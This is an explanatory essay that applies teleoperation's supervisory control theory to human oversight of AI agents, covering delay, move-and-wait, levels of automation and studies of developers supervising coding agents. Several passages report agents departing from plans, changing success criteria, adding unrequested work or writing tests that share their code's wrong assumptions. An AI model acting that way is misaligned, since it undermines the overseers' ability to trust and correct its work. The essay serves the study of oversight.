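# Supervisory control theory from teleoperation applied to overseeing AI agents

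## Remote manipulation, signal delay and the idea of supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals, gives it instructions and checks the results, while a computer runs the moment-to-moment control loop. Engineers developed the approach in the 1960s for mechanical arms in space and extended it in the 1970s to vehicles on the sea floor. In both places, signal delays could be too long for a person to steer well by watching. Office work now includes a similar arrangement, in which a person gives an AI agent an instruction, the agent carries out dozens of steps, and the person checks the result. Supervisory control theory deals with how much to delegate at once, when to check and when to step in, which anyone overseeing an agent must also decide. Its answers may not carry over unchanged, since the experiments behind it used real and simulated robots.

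### Teleoperators and their delays

A teleoperator is a machine that senses and acts at a distance under a person's control. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan lists its minimum parts as artificial sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and communication channels to and from the operator. Raymond Goertz built the first modern teleoperators at Argonne National Laboratory in the 1940s to handle radioactive material behind a shielding wall. The operator moved a "master" arm on the safe side of the wall, and a "slave" arm on the other side copied the movement with almost no lag.

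People later used teleoperators in places that were dangerous or expensive to reach. In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. The crewed submersible Alvin became entangled while marking the bomb, and a remotely controlled vehicle, CURV I, attached the lines and raised the bomb. Brooks and Sheridan (1979) describe this as the moment when such vehicles matured, in *Superman*, an MIT report on computer-aided underwater manipulation.

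Longer distances introduced a delay that Goertz's arms did not have. The round-trip delay, which is the time between an operator's command and the first sight of its effect, averages 2.6 seconds for a manipulator on the Moon, according to an article by William Ferrell and Sheridan in IEEE Spectrum (1967). The article also gives a minimum of 188 seconds for Mars. Light takes about that long to travel one way at the planets' closest approach, so the round trip takes a little over six minutes. The planets are usually further apart, and *Space Telerobotics*, by Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013), gives round-trip delays ranging from a few hundred milliseconds for low Earth orbit to tens of minutes for Mars.

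Signal delay can depend more on the signal's route than on the distance to the robot. *Time-delayed operation of a telerobot via geosynchronous relay*, which describes work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a loop delay of half a second to two seconds for controlling a robot in Earth orbit from the ground through geosynchronous satellites, depending on the number of relays. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, reports a delay of six to seven seconds for ROTEX, a German robot arm that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993. ROKVISS, a later German arm on the outside of the International Space Station, had a direct link to its ground station and a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Both arms were in low orbit, but the delay for ROTEX was roughly 300 times as long.

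Under water, the speed of sound limits remote control. A cable carries signals quickly, but at great depth its weight and drag hamper the vehicle. *Coping with delays*, an account of an untethered undersea vehicle, explains that without a cable, an acoustic link is the only suitable long-range channel. Sound travels through water at about 1,600 metres per second, so for a vehicle 1,600 metres down, a command takes one second to arrive and the first part of a picture takes another second to come back. An acoustic link also carries much less data. Brooks and Sheridan compare its 30,000 bits per second with 3 million for optical fibre, and estimate that a coarse picture of 128 by 128 pixels would need two further seconds to assemble on the surface. The operator would therefore wait four seconds to see the whole result. At 6,100 metres, the depth a vehicle must reach to have access to 98 percent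 of the ocean floor, sound alone needs more than seven seconds for the round trip, nearly three times the delay to the Moon and back.

According to the relay study, even much shorter delays impair the operator's performance once they exceed a few hundred milliseconds. For direct control with force feedback and live stereo video, Fong and colleagues set the maximum delay at 25 milliseconds.

### Why steering on old pictures fails

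An open-loop action is carried out without feedback on its result, while a closed-loop action uses that feedback. Brooks and Sheridan give the example of a dark living room, where they observe that most people turn on the light with the wall switch rather than the lamp on the end table. The switch is always in the same place beside the door, so a person in the doorway can press it without seeing it. This is close to open-loop action, although the person still senses where their own arm is. The lamp may have moved during the day, so the person has to feel around for it and correct their reach as they go, which is closed-loop action.

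Closed-loop control is normally more forgiving than open-loop control, because the operator can watch the motion and correct it. Delay undermines this advantage, because the operator is correcting for a situation that has already passed. Suppose an operator on Earth moves a robotic arm on the Moon towards a handle at 2 centimetres per second, and orders it to stop when the screen shows it at the handle. The picture is 1.3 seconds old and the order takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive, so the arm overshoots by 5.2 centimetres. If the operator then reverses the arm at the same speed and again waits for the screen to show it at the handle, it overshoots by the same amount on the other side.

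A simple model shows how slowly the operator would have to go. Let *x* be the distance still to cover and *T* the round-trip delay, and suppose the operator sets the arm's speed in proportion to the distance visible on the screen, with *k* for the strength of the reaction:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

The arm settles without overshoot only if *kT* is no greater than 1/e, about 0.37. Between that value and π/2, about 1.57, it swings back and forth past the target by smaller and smaller amounts. Above π/2 the swings grow. With the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds, an arm 10 centimetres from its target can approach at no more than about 1.4 centimetres per second without overshooting. With a delay of six minutes, the limit is a tenth of a millimetre per second. This rule leaves out people's ability to anticipate, so the numbers are only a guide to how quickly the problem grows with delay.

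Force feedback makes the effects of signal delay worse. If the control stick pushes back whenever the remote arm meets resistance, a delayed push can move the operator's hand and send an unintended command. Sheridan writes that continuous delayed force feedback to the controlling hand makes the system unstable, both in theory and in experiments.

### From direct control to supervisory control

Ferrell came to MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory in 1961 and studied what people do when their view of a remote hand arrives late. In his early work, published in 1965, the operator controlled the hand directly. Operators tended to make one movement without feedback, then stop and wait for the picture to catch up before making the next. This strategy, now called move-and-wait, was accurate but slow. The same difficulties soon appeared on a real mission with Surveyor, an early unmanned lunar lander.

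Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 article in IEEE Spectrum started from the time lost to waiting. Every open-loop move adds one delay, so the time a job takes depends on the number of moves. A job of twenty moves involves 52 seconds of waiting if the machine is on the Moon and about two hours if it is on Mars. Nobody can shorten the delay, but a designer can reduce the number of moves by giving the machine enough autonomy to complete more of the task on a single command.

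One option was to build a robot that handled nearly everything by itself. Ferrell and Sheridan preferred to split control into two levels. A computer at the remote site would run the manipulator, process feedback and make simple, routine decisions. The operator would set sequences of subgoals now and then, adjust the machine's settings, and make up for its limited judgement. Both designs need some intelligence in the machine, but the supervised design also depends on a person's continuing involvement.

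The result is two nested loops:

```
            slow loop                      fast loop
person  <--------------->  computer  <--------------->  task
         goals, reports              actions, sensing
```

The fast loop runs between the computer and the task, so the long-distance channel doesn't delay it. If the command is to close a hand on an object, the computer reads the touch sensors and stops the fingers. In the slow loop, the person sends goals to the computer and the computer sends back reports. IEEE Spectrum suggests that "OK" may be enough after a successful manoeuvre, while fixing a failure in a complex system may take a lot of communication. The article also describes a third loop, in which the operator's own computer models the remote machine and predicts what it will do.

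Supervisory control takes its name from the supervision of people at work. A human supervisor plans the work of subordinates, teaches them, monitors them and corrects them, and Brooks and Sheridan assign the same duties to the operator of a remote machine. Direct and supervisory control are the ends of a scale, with many mixtures between. In surgery, for instance, researchers have proposed that the robot cancel out the motion of a beating heart while the surgeon guides the instrument, which Niemeyer and colleagues class as shared control. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity were near the supervisory end of the scale. Controllers on Earth sent them a sequence of commands each day and received recorded data in return.

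Delay was the main reason for the idea, but not the only one. An IEEE Spectrum article lists three conditions that can keep an operator from working as if on the spot: a signal degraded by noise or a shortage of power, an operator who is disabled or has other tasks, and a long transmission delay. The article credits James Reswick, Harry Mergler and their students at the Case Institute of Technology with the first computer-run manipulator under an operator's supervision. The device let a quadriplegic person handle tableware and involved no great distance.

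Undersea work widened the subject further. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed underwater search, object recovery and manipulation, and treated the operator's performance as dependent on the degree of automation and the demands of the task. They also covered command languages, the division of roles between person and computer, and models of supervisory control, so delay was now one consideration among several. A year later, Brooks and Sheridan tested a working system on tasks such as fetching tools, removing nuts and turning valves, with no delay and a good view. They concluded that supervisory control could still improve on every kind of manual control they tried, except a master-slave arm with force feedback. This result matters for AI agents because it means the case for supervision does not depend on signal delay.

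### AI agents and what corresponds to what

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly calling software tools and reading the results. A language model by itself only produces text, so it calls a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, such as to open a file, run a program, search the web or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request.

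A turn is the agent's work from a person's instruction until the agent stops or is interrupted. An approval is a point at which the agent pauses until a person permits its next action or group of actions. Suppose the owner of a web shop asks an agent to find out why the order form rejects some postcodes. The agent searches the shop's code, opens four files, finds a faulty rule, rewrites it and runs the tests. Then it pauses to ask for permission to put the change on the live site. This pause is an approval, and the work before it might take fifteen tool calls. The owner says yes, the agent installs the change and reports back, and the turn ends.

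| Teleoperation | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Remote arm or vehicle | The agent and its tools |
| Sea floor, orbit, lunar surface | Files, programs, websites, accounts |
| One movement | One tool call |
| Fast loop between computer and task | Repeated cycle of tool call and result |
| Command for a piece of the task | Instruction that opens a turn |
| Pause to see the result of a move | Approval, or the end of a turn |
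| Signal delay | Time a person needs to see and understand what was done |

The table is an analogy and is not based on any experiment. How well it holds depends on whether an agent behaves predictably enough to count as the kind of machine the theory was developed for.

Its last row shows the main reversal. In teleoperation the channel causes the delay, and the operator waits for the picture. With an agent, the record of what happened usually reaches the screen almost at once, and the slow part is the person, who has to notice that the agent has stopped, read what it did and decide whether it was right. Sometimes the agent is the slow part, as when a turn runs for an hour while its owner waits. But in the web-shop example, the fifteen tool calls may take a minute or two, and reading the changed code carefully may well take longer.

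Signal delay on a given link is the same whether the arm has moved a centimetre or a metre, but a person's reading time grows with the amount and difficulty of the work. It also grows when other tasks compete for attention, the condition that Ferrell and Sheridan listed first in 1967. Someone who is tired of approvals can cut the reading time by clicking "yes" without reading, whereas an operator on Earth cannot see what is happening on the Moon before the signal arrives.

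## The supervisor's five tasks and how they change with AI agents

Sheridan divides a supervisor's work into five tasks: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. He developed the list for machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, which mostly follow a procedure that a person has worked out. An AI agent works out much of the procedure itself. Two 2026 studies of how software developers supervise such agents both describe people who put much of their effort into planning beforehand and checking afterwards.

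### Plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn

| Task | What the supervisor needs | What the supervisor produces |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | An understanding of the job and of what the machine can do | A goal, limits and an overall approach |
| Teach | The plan, and a language the machine accepts | Instructions |
| Monitor | Reports during the run, and an idea of what normal progress looks like | A decision to let the machine continue or to step in |
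| Intervene | A way to stop the machine or take over | New instructions, or work done by hand |
| Learn | A memory or record of what happened | A better basis for the next plan |

In Brooks and Sheridan's SUPERMAN system, described in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a job and the machine carried out well-defined subtasks. A plan for removing nuts from bolts on the sea floor and putting them in a box would have the operator find each nut and the machine do the turning and pulling.

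To teach the machine, the operator places its hand on a nut and presses a button to record the position. Other buttons add commands to grip with a set force, make half a turn and pull. If the hand meets resistance, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and starts again. The program stores positions relative to the starting point, so it works on a nut anywhere. Another short program drops the nut in the box, which is always in the same place.

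The operator then monitors the arm as it runs. A stop button freezes all movement, and pulling on the master arm gives the operator direct control. Taking over is awkward because the master and slave arms may be in different positions, and the operator has to deal with the mismatch first. The operator can also intervene by changing, inserting or deleting a line in the program. Once the program works, the operator saves it and can run it on the next nut by pressing one button.

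The web-shop owner from the earlier example goes through the same tasks. In planning, the owner decides which postcodes the order form should accept and that the payment code must not change. Teaching means writing this down for the agent. While monitoring, the owner sees that the agent is about to delete the postcode check, which would let through orders with no postcode. The owner intervenes by stopping the agent and telling it to keep the check. Afterwards, the owner learns to mention existing checks in the next instruction.

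Loops connect the five tasks. An intervention that changes the instructions leads back to teaching, and a finished job leads through learning to the next plan:

```
plan ----> teach ----> monitor ----> intervene ----> learn
  ^          ^                           |             |
  |          +---------------------------+             |
  +----------------------------------------------------+
```

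Planning and monitoring both depend on the supervisor's mental model, meaning their expectations about how the machine and the job will behave. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, measures how specific a mental model is separately from how accurate it is. Suppose a job could be in any of 16 states, all equally likely. A supervisor who is certain that it is in one of them has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of knowledge by this measure, even if the supervisor is wrong. One of Sheridan's measures of error is

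*C* = Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the supervisor gives to state *i* and *q*ᵢ is the true probability. *C* is zero when the two agree everywhere. It becomes infinite if the supervisor gives no chance at all to something that can happen. Sheridan considers this sensible, because under Bayes's rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. A shop owner who is certain that the agent would never delete a check won't look for a missing one.

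Even a supervisor with an accurate mental model may not detect a fault in time. Sheridan notes that a faulty part may go unnoticed while nobody is using it, and that an abnormal reading may come from a fault further upstream. The same happens in software, where a failed test can point to a correct file that depends on a broken one.

Sheridan did not always use five tasks. His 1984 list has six, with a separate item for discovering that the machine has failed or finished. His essay *Automation* also has six, but it calls teaching "programming" and adds diagnosing problems. The list is therefore best treated as a convenient way to divide the work, and it's reasonable to redraw it for a new kind of machine.

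### Seven stages with coding agents

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, September 2026) redrew it for AI coding agents. Most of the researchers work at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea. They recruited 20 developers who regularly used coding agents and had at least three years of experience, then excluded one who could not use their normal set-up during the session, leaving 19.

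Each session took place over Zoom and lasted about 90 minutes. After a short interview, the developer spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own work, thinking aloud while the researchers watched. The tasks included fixing bugs in a trading system, moving a blog to a different database and adding sound effects to a game. The developer then spent about 30 minutes drawing a diagram of how they supervise agents. The researchers built a first version of their framework from eight sessions and checked it against each of the other eleven, removing one stage and adding one loop in the process.

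| Sheridan's task | Stages with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan, which includes the first instructions |
| Teach | Teach, for corrections only |
| Monitor | Monitor or Wait during the run, Review after it |
| Intervene | Teach or Manual Fix |
| Learn | Update Assets |

Initial teaching merged into planning because the agent can read the plan. The SUPERMAN operator had to turn an intention into grips, turns and pulls, whereas a developer writes the goal, the limits and the test of success in ordinary language, and the agent works from that text. As one participant put it, "the planning itself was the teaching." Developers often revised the plan several times before handing it over, and some asked the agent or another AI to criticise it. The only separate teaching left was in follow-up messages that corrected misunderstandings or reported bugs.

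Waiting became a separate stage because developers often stopped watching. Some planned the next task or supervised another agent, and one participant sometimes watched YouTube. Others read the agent's output for a while, did something else and came back. Sheridan's list doesn't include waiting, although an operator with several robots would also have to look away from most of them. The theory of monitoring addresses how often a supervisor should look back.

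Review became a separate task because developers did much of their checking after the agent had finished. They read the changed code, ran tests and tried out the new feature. One developer explained that a plan cannot capture everything the developer wants, so the agent guesses, and the developer can see those guesses only in the result. Sheridan treated this checking as part of monitoring, though his 1984 item about discovering failure or completion is close to it. When developers found a problem, they either told the agent what to change or made the change by hand, which was sometimes quicker.

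The loops also changed. After correcting the agent, developers went back to monitoring and then reviewed again, while after a manual fix they went straight back to review. Developers who noticed a fundamental problem during a run stopped the agent and returned to planning. In Sheridan's diagram, an intervention leads back only as far as teaching. With a coding agent, planning and initial teaching are the same step, so a serious mistake sends the developer back to planning.

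In Sheridan's account, learning improves the supervisor's own understanding. Developers also recorded lessons in files, such as a project's rules or a list of past mistakes, that the agent reads at the start of later tasks. Park and colleagues call this optional stage Update Assets. The SUPERMAN operator did something similar by saving a working program for the next nut. But SUPERMAN would run the saved commands exactly, whereas an agent has to interpret a written rule and may fail to apply it.

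The researchers explained Sheridan's five tasks to participants before asking them to draw. They said the diagrams need not follow the five tasks, but acknowledge that seeing the tasks first may have shaped what participants drew. This casts most doubt on the parts that match Sheridan's tasks, such as Plan and Monitor, and less on Wait and Review, which participants added themselves. Being watched may also have changed how participants worked, and a 40-minute task cannot show how someone supervises a project over several weeks.

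### What developers wrote on Reddit

Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in online discussions. They collected 41,757 posts from three developer forums on Reddit, dated from 17 May to 17 August 2026, and narrowed them down with filters and a language model that marked passages matching any of the seven stages. They ranked the threads by the number of marked passages, took the top 100, including ties, and removed one that mainly promoted a product. This left 102 threads with 12,912 comments.

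In a random sample of 30 of these threads, the researchers identified 1,114 relevant passages. About a third (366) were about Review, followed by Update Assets (230) and Plan (204). Only 73 were about monitoring, almost the same as waiting (74). The counts reflect what people chose to write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. The counts also cannot confirm that seven is the right number of stages, because the researchers selected the threads by searching for those seven.

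The comments are more useful for showing what supervisors find difficult. Park and colleagues identify three demands that recur across several stages: keeping the agent to what the developer intended, getting code that is good as well as working, and continuing to understand a program the developer isn't writing. Agents changed the criteria for success or added work that nobody had requested. Repeated corrections could make matters worse, as an agent began to build on its own earlier assumptions.

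Developers responded by putting more effort into planning. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could alter and what it must leave alone. Others broke features into smaller pieces than they would for their own work, and some gave each piece an explicit stopping condition. One developer reported that agents with good plans could run for days without interruption. Park and colleagues did not test such claims, and they list the effect of planning on later corrections as a question for future research.

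Some developers also automated part of the supervision by having one agent review another's work, often using models from different companies in the hope that they would make different mistakes. Others used hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points, for instance to test the code after every edit. One developer preferred hooks to written guidance because an agent could overlook the guidance as its working memory filled up, while a hook ran every time. A supervisor who uses a hook mainly has to check that the hook itself is right, rather than whether the agent followed an instruction file.

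### Oversight with little watching

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, reached similar conclusions by a different route. They interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve also worked for the researchers' own employer, Microsoft, though on separate teams. The researchers did not give participants a definition of oversight. They asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run, then grouped the answers into four forms of oversight:

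- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing commands it may not use or writing a file of standing instructions.
- Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent and dividing the job into parts. One developer sometimes wrote the central piece of code to show the agent what was wanted.
- Real-time monitoring means following the agent's actions and reasoning during the run and stepping in if necessary.
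- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the finished work.

Participants rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually just skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because participants gave agents small tasks. A small task finishes quickly and is fairly easy to check at the end, so watching it is less useful. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by comparing small tasks with large ones. Agents now run for longer than many did in mid-2025, so the finding may not hold for today's longer tasks.

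Another reason may be that intervention didn't work well. One developer said that giving an agent the missing information halfway through did not get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This matches the loop back to planning in the KAIST study. If the usual remedy is to start again, watching mainly saves the time the agent would have spent on the wrong approach. That saving may be small for an agent that can only edit files in a test copy, but stopping an agent early could prevent real harm if it can send emails or delete customer records.

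Participants discussed review more than any other form of oversight, and it was hard work. Developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own. They also felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

To save time, they treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The plan may not be a reliable guide, since developers in the Reddit comments complained that agents departed from their plans. Tests are more reliable if a person has checked that they cover the right cases, but an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in both.

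Both studies support the importance of planning and review, and Dhanorkar and colleagues reached this finding without showing participants Sheridan's list. They acknowledge that their question about before, during and after may have encouraged a neat division by time. Both studies cover only software developers, who have tests and tools for comparing versions of a file. Neither measured whether any way of supervising reduces errors.

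### Levels of automation and levels of autonomy

The five tasks describe what a supervisor does, but they don't specify how much the supervisor has handed over. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for this in 1978. They did not think that fully autonomous undersea robots were possible with the technology of the time, and intermediate levels offered a way to get some of the benefit. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in roughly these terms:

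| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
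| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

When the web-shop agent asks for approval before changing the live site, it is operating at level 5. If it made the change and then reported it, that would be level 7. At level 10, there is almost no role left for a supervisor. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) concluded that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the person must be able to set subgoals.

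A common objection is that a single number doesn't show which function the computer has taken over. The web-shop agent searches the code and works out the cause without asking, then waits for approval before changing the site. "Level 5" describes only the final step. A different agent might ask which files it could read and then install its changes unsupervised. It could get the same number on average but would be much more dangerous.

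Parasuraman and colleagues answer this by dividing automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. They recommend choosing the levels first by their effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Under this approach, the shop owner might let the agent read and analyse freely but keep the decision to change the site.

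*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) supports the idea that it matters which function is automated. It compared different divisions of work between person and computer in a simulated control task. In normal conditions, people did best when the computer carried out the chosen actions. When the automation failed, though, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the actions could therefore look good or bad depending on whether the experiment included a failure.

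The evidence for such models is weaker in real workplaces. In a response to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning share many of his doubts about how well studies support the predictions of levels-of-automation models. They agree that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that research should move away from artificial tasks. The four functions are still useful for describing a design, but a designer cannot predict from them alone how well people will perform.

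*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The agent calls on an approver only for risky or difficult steps, and an observer can only watch or stop the agent. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still have an operator.

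The objection to a single scale applies here too, because one agent may need approval for a payment and none for a web search. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a single number is still convenient for that kind of limit. It is less suited to describing how somebody works, because a developer in the KAIST study could be a collaborator while writing the plan and an observer while watching YouTube, with the same agent and within the same hour.

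## Move-and-wait as a way of working through a delay

The five tasks and the levels of autonomy do not specify how much a machine should do before its supervisor looks at the result. Operators of remote arms in the early 1960s answered this question with move-and-wait, a strategy that keeps control stable despite a delay. Researchers soon found that they could predict how much time it adds.

### How the strategy works

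Suppose an operator with a round-trip delay of 3 seconds wants to bring a peg to a hole 30 centimetres away.

1. While the arm is still, the operator looks at the screen and judges the distance.
2. The operator moves the control by 30 centimetres in one go, without using the screen as a guide.
3. The operator holds the control still until the whole movement has appeared on the screen.
4. The picture now shows the peg 3 centimetres short, so the operator makes a 3-centimetre correction and waits again.

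Waiting works because a delayed picture of the arm stays accurate as long as the arm is at rest. Once the operator has held still for a full round-trip delay, the screen shows the arm's current position.

A short calculation shows why this is stable. Suppose that each move misses by a fraction *r* of the distance it was meant to cover. If the starting distance is *e*₀, the distance left after *n* moves is

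*e*ₙ = *r*ⁿ · *e*₀

If *r* is one tenth, a distance of 30 centimetres shrinks to 3 centimetres, then 3 millimetres, then 0.3 millimetres. The formula does not include the delay, so an operator who waits gets closer with every move as long as *r* is below one. A longer delay only makes each move take longer, whereas it can make continuous steering unstable.

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators adopted the move-and-wait strategy spontaneously. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, saw it in every person he tested, although he had not suggested any technique and none of them knew the earlier research. At first they moved too far in every direction, but they overshot less with practice.

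Operators probably adopt move-and-wait partly because habits that work without delay fail at once with it. Black's operators watched the arm on a television screen, which made depth hard to judge. When there was no delay, they coped by moving the object quickly back and forth around its destination until it looked right, but with a delay of several seconds they could not match what they saw to what their hand was doing. Practice does not seem to remove the difficulty. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* cites experiments by Held and colleagues in which people essentially could not adapt their movements to delays as short as 0.3 seconds. If people can't learn to steer through the delay, the obvious alternative is to stop and wait.

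### Predicting the time a job will take

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured the effect of delay using a simple manipulator. Its hand could move in two directions and close two parallel fingers. The operator had to grasp a small block, and could see the remote hand but not the controlling one. The equipment delayed the operator's commands by 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

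The job took longer as the delay increased. More usefully, under certain circumstances Sheridan and Ferrell could predict the completion time under delay from measurements that did not involve delay. Ferrell then modified the method, applied it to simple and complex tasks, and reported accurate predictions from data collected without delay.

In its basic form, the prediction is

*t* = *t*₀ + *N* · (*t*ᵣ + *t*d)

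where *t*₀ is the time the job takes without delay, *N* is the number of waits, *t*ᵣ is the operator's reaction time and *t*d is the round-trip delay. The operator still has to make all the movements that the job needs without delay, which accounts for *t*₀. Each wait then adds the delay itself, plus the moment the operator needs to react to the new picture. Sheridan and Ferrell set that reaction time at 0.2 seconds.

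Suppose a job takes 10 seconds without delay and needs six waits. With a 3-second delay, it takes 10 + 6 × 3.2 = 29.2 seconds. If the operator can do it with three waits, it takes 19.6 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other delays.

| Round-trip delay | Six waits | Three waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 14 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 29 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 7.6 seconds (acoustic link to 6,100 metres) | 57 seconds | 33 seconds |
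| 376 seconds (Mars at its closest) | 38 minutes | 19 minutes |

Halving the number of waits saves little time when the delay is half a second, but on Mars it nearly halves the length of the job, because almost all the time is spent waiting.

A longer version of the equation appears in Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*:

*t* = *t*ᵣ + Σ(*t*mᵢ + *t*wᵢ) + *N* · (*t*ᵣ + *t*d) + *t*g + *t*d

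This version splits the undelayed time into an initial reaction, the individual movements *t*mᵢ, the pauses *t*wᵢ after them and the time *t*g to close the fingers. The pauses must exclude the signal delay, or the equation would count it twice. The only real addition is the last *t*d, which occurs once per job and is the delay before the operator can see that the fingers have closed on the object. In the example with six waits, it raises the total from 29.2 to 32.2 seconds. Each extra wait adds the same amount of time in both versions.

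### Why harder jobs need more waits

The number of waits depends on how difficult the movement is. Ferrell measured difficulty by comparing the distance to be covered with the error that the task allows. The usual form of this measure, from Fitts's law of human movement, is

*I* = log₂(2*A* / *B*)

where *A* is the distance to the target and *B* is the width of the target. *I* is called the index of difficulty, and its unit is the bit. Moving 16 centimetres to a target 2 centimetres wide has a difficulty of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the target is only 1 centimetre wide, the difficulty is 5 bits.

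The error formula from earlier links this index to the number of moves. The operator has finished when the remaining distance is no more than half the target's width, so that *r*ᴺ · *A* ≤ *B*/2. Rearranging gives

*N* ≥ *I* / log₂(1/*r*)

If each move leaves a quarter of the distance, it removes 2 bits of difficulty, so a 4-bit movement needs two moves and an 8-bit movement needs four. Halving the target's width adds only one bit, so the work grows by far less than a factor of two. These figures are averages, because real errors vary from move to move. Ferrell used a simple statistical model to predict the number of moves needed for positioning in one dimension, and its predictions agreed with what his operators did.

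The time equation assumes that *N* stays the same whatever the delay, which may not hold for very long delays. An operator who waits six minutes for each picture has good reason to plan each move more carefully, which would reduce *N*. But a tired operator may let the control slip during a long wait and need extra moves to correct it.

### Black's test with a full arm

Results from the 1963 manipulator might not have applied to a working arm because the manipulator was so simple. Black tested this at MIT with an Argonne E-2, a master-slave arm that copied the position and rotation of the operator's hand in all six degrees of freedom. He switched off its force feedback, so the operators could rely only on a television picture.

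He produced the delay with two video recorders. The first recorded the picture on a tape that ran to the second, 26.25 inches away, which played it back. At 7.5 inches per second, the tape took 3.5 seconds to get there. The operators sat behind black curtains and heard white noise through headphones so that they couldn't pick up undelayed clues from the sound of the motors.

Three students who had never used a remote manipulator took part. They practised for four and a half hours, by which point Black judged that they had stopped improving. They then stacked one block on another, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate with a central hole over an upright peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version. The blocks were 1.5 or 0.5 inches wide, and the half-inch pegs had to fit holes of 1 inch or 0.625 inches. Each student did each version ten times with the delay and ten times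 without it, for a total of 360 trials.

The delay made every task take roughly ten times as long. In four of the six versions, the factor was between nine and eleven. Black considered this a coincidence of the delay he had chosen, which is consistent with the time equation. If *N* stays the same, the tasks would take nearly eight times as long with the Moon's direct delay of 2.6 seconds, and about 15 times as long through a relay satellite, for which Black gives an Earth–Moon delay of five to six seconds.

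Black counted the waits in each trial from the video recordings. Average completion time rose almost linearly with the average number of waits, both for whole tasks and for their parts. Some of this rise was inevitable because each wait adds 3.5 seconds by definition, but the time spent moving also rose in step with the number of waits, which was less predictable. Black used only one delay and counted the waits afterwards, so he confirmed the linear relationship but did not test whether Ferrell's equation could predict a new case.

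Black divided the time for each task into getting the object, transporting it and positioning it. With the delay, getting took about the same share of the total as without it, transporting took a smaller share, and positioning took a larger one. The operators covered open space in a few big moves, then made many small ones to line the object up, with a wait after each.

Small differences in precision could also matter more with the delay. When the operators placed the plate, the size of the hole had a statistically reliable effect on positioning time only with the delay. In the peg task, however, the effect was very clear without the delay and doubtful with it. Black thought poor depth perception had blurred the result, because the operators often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it, whatever the hole's size. The share of time spent on positioning is therefore better evidence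 than the effect of hole size.

The delay also made completion times less predictable. Black divided the standard deviation of the times by their average, because longer jobs naturally vary more. On this measure, the delay increased the variation in total time by a factor of 1.4 for the easy versions and 1.5 for the hard ones. The number of waits varied by about as much, which probably explains the increase. In the peg task, for example, operators took an average of 1.9 seconds longer to move the peg the same distance when the final hole was small. One extra cautious stop in every second trial would account for the difference.

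### What limits the size of a move

Larger moves make a job faster because they require fewer waits. The most common reason to make smaller ones is precision. Suppose each move misses by up to a tenth of its length. If a fragile object is 2 centimetres from the path, the operator can safely move up to 20 centimetres at a time. If the gap is only 2 millimetres, the limit is 2 centimetres. Covering 40 centimetres then takes 20 moves instead of two, and with a 3-second delay the waiting increases from about 6 seconds to 60.

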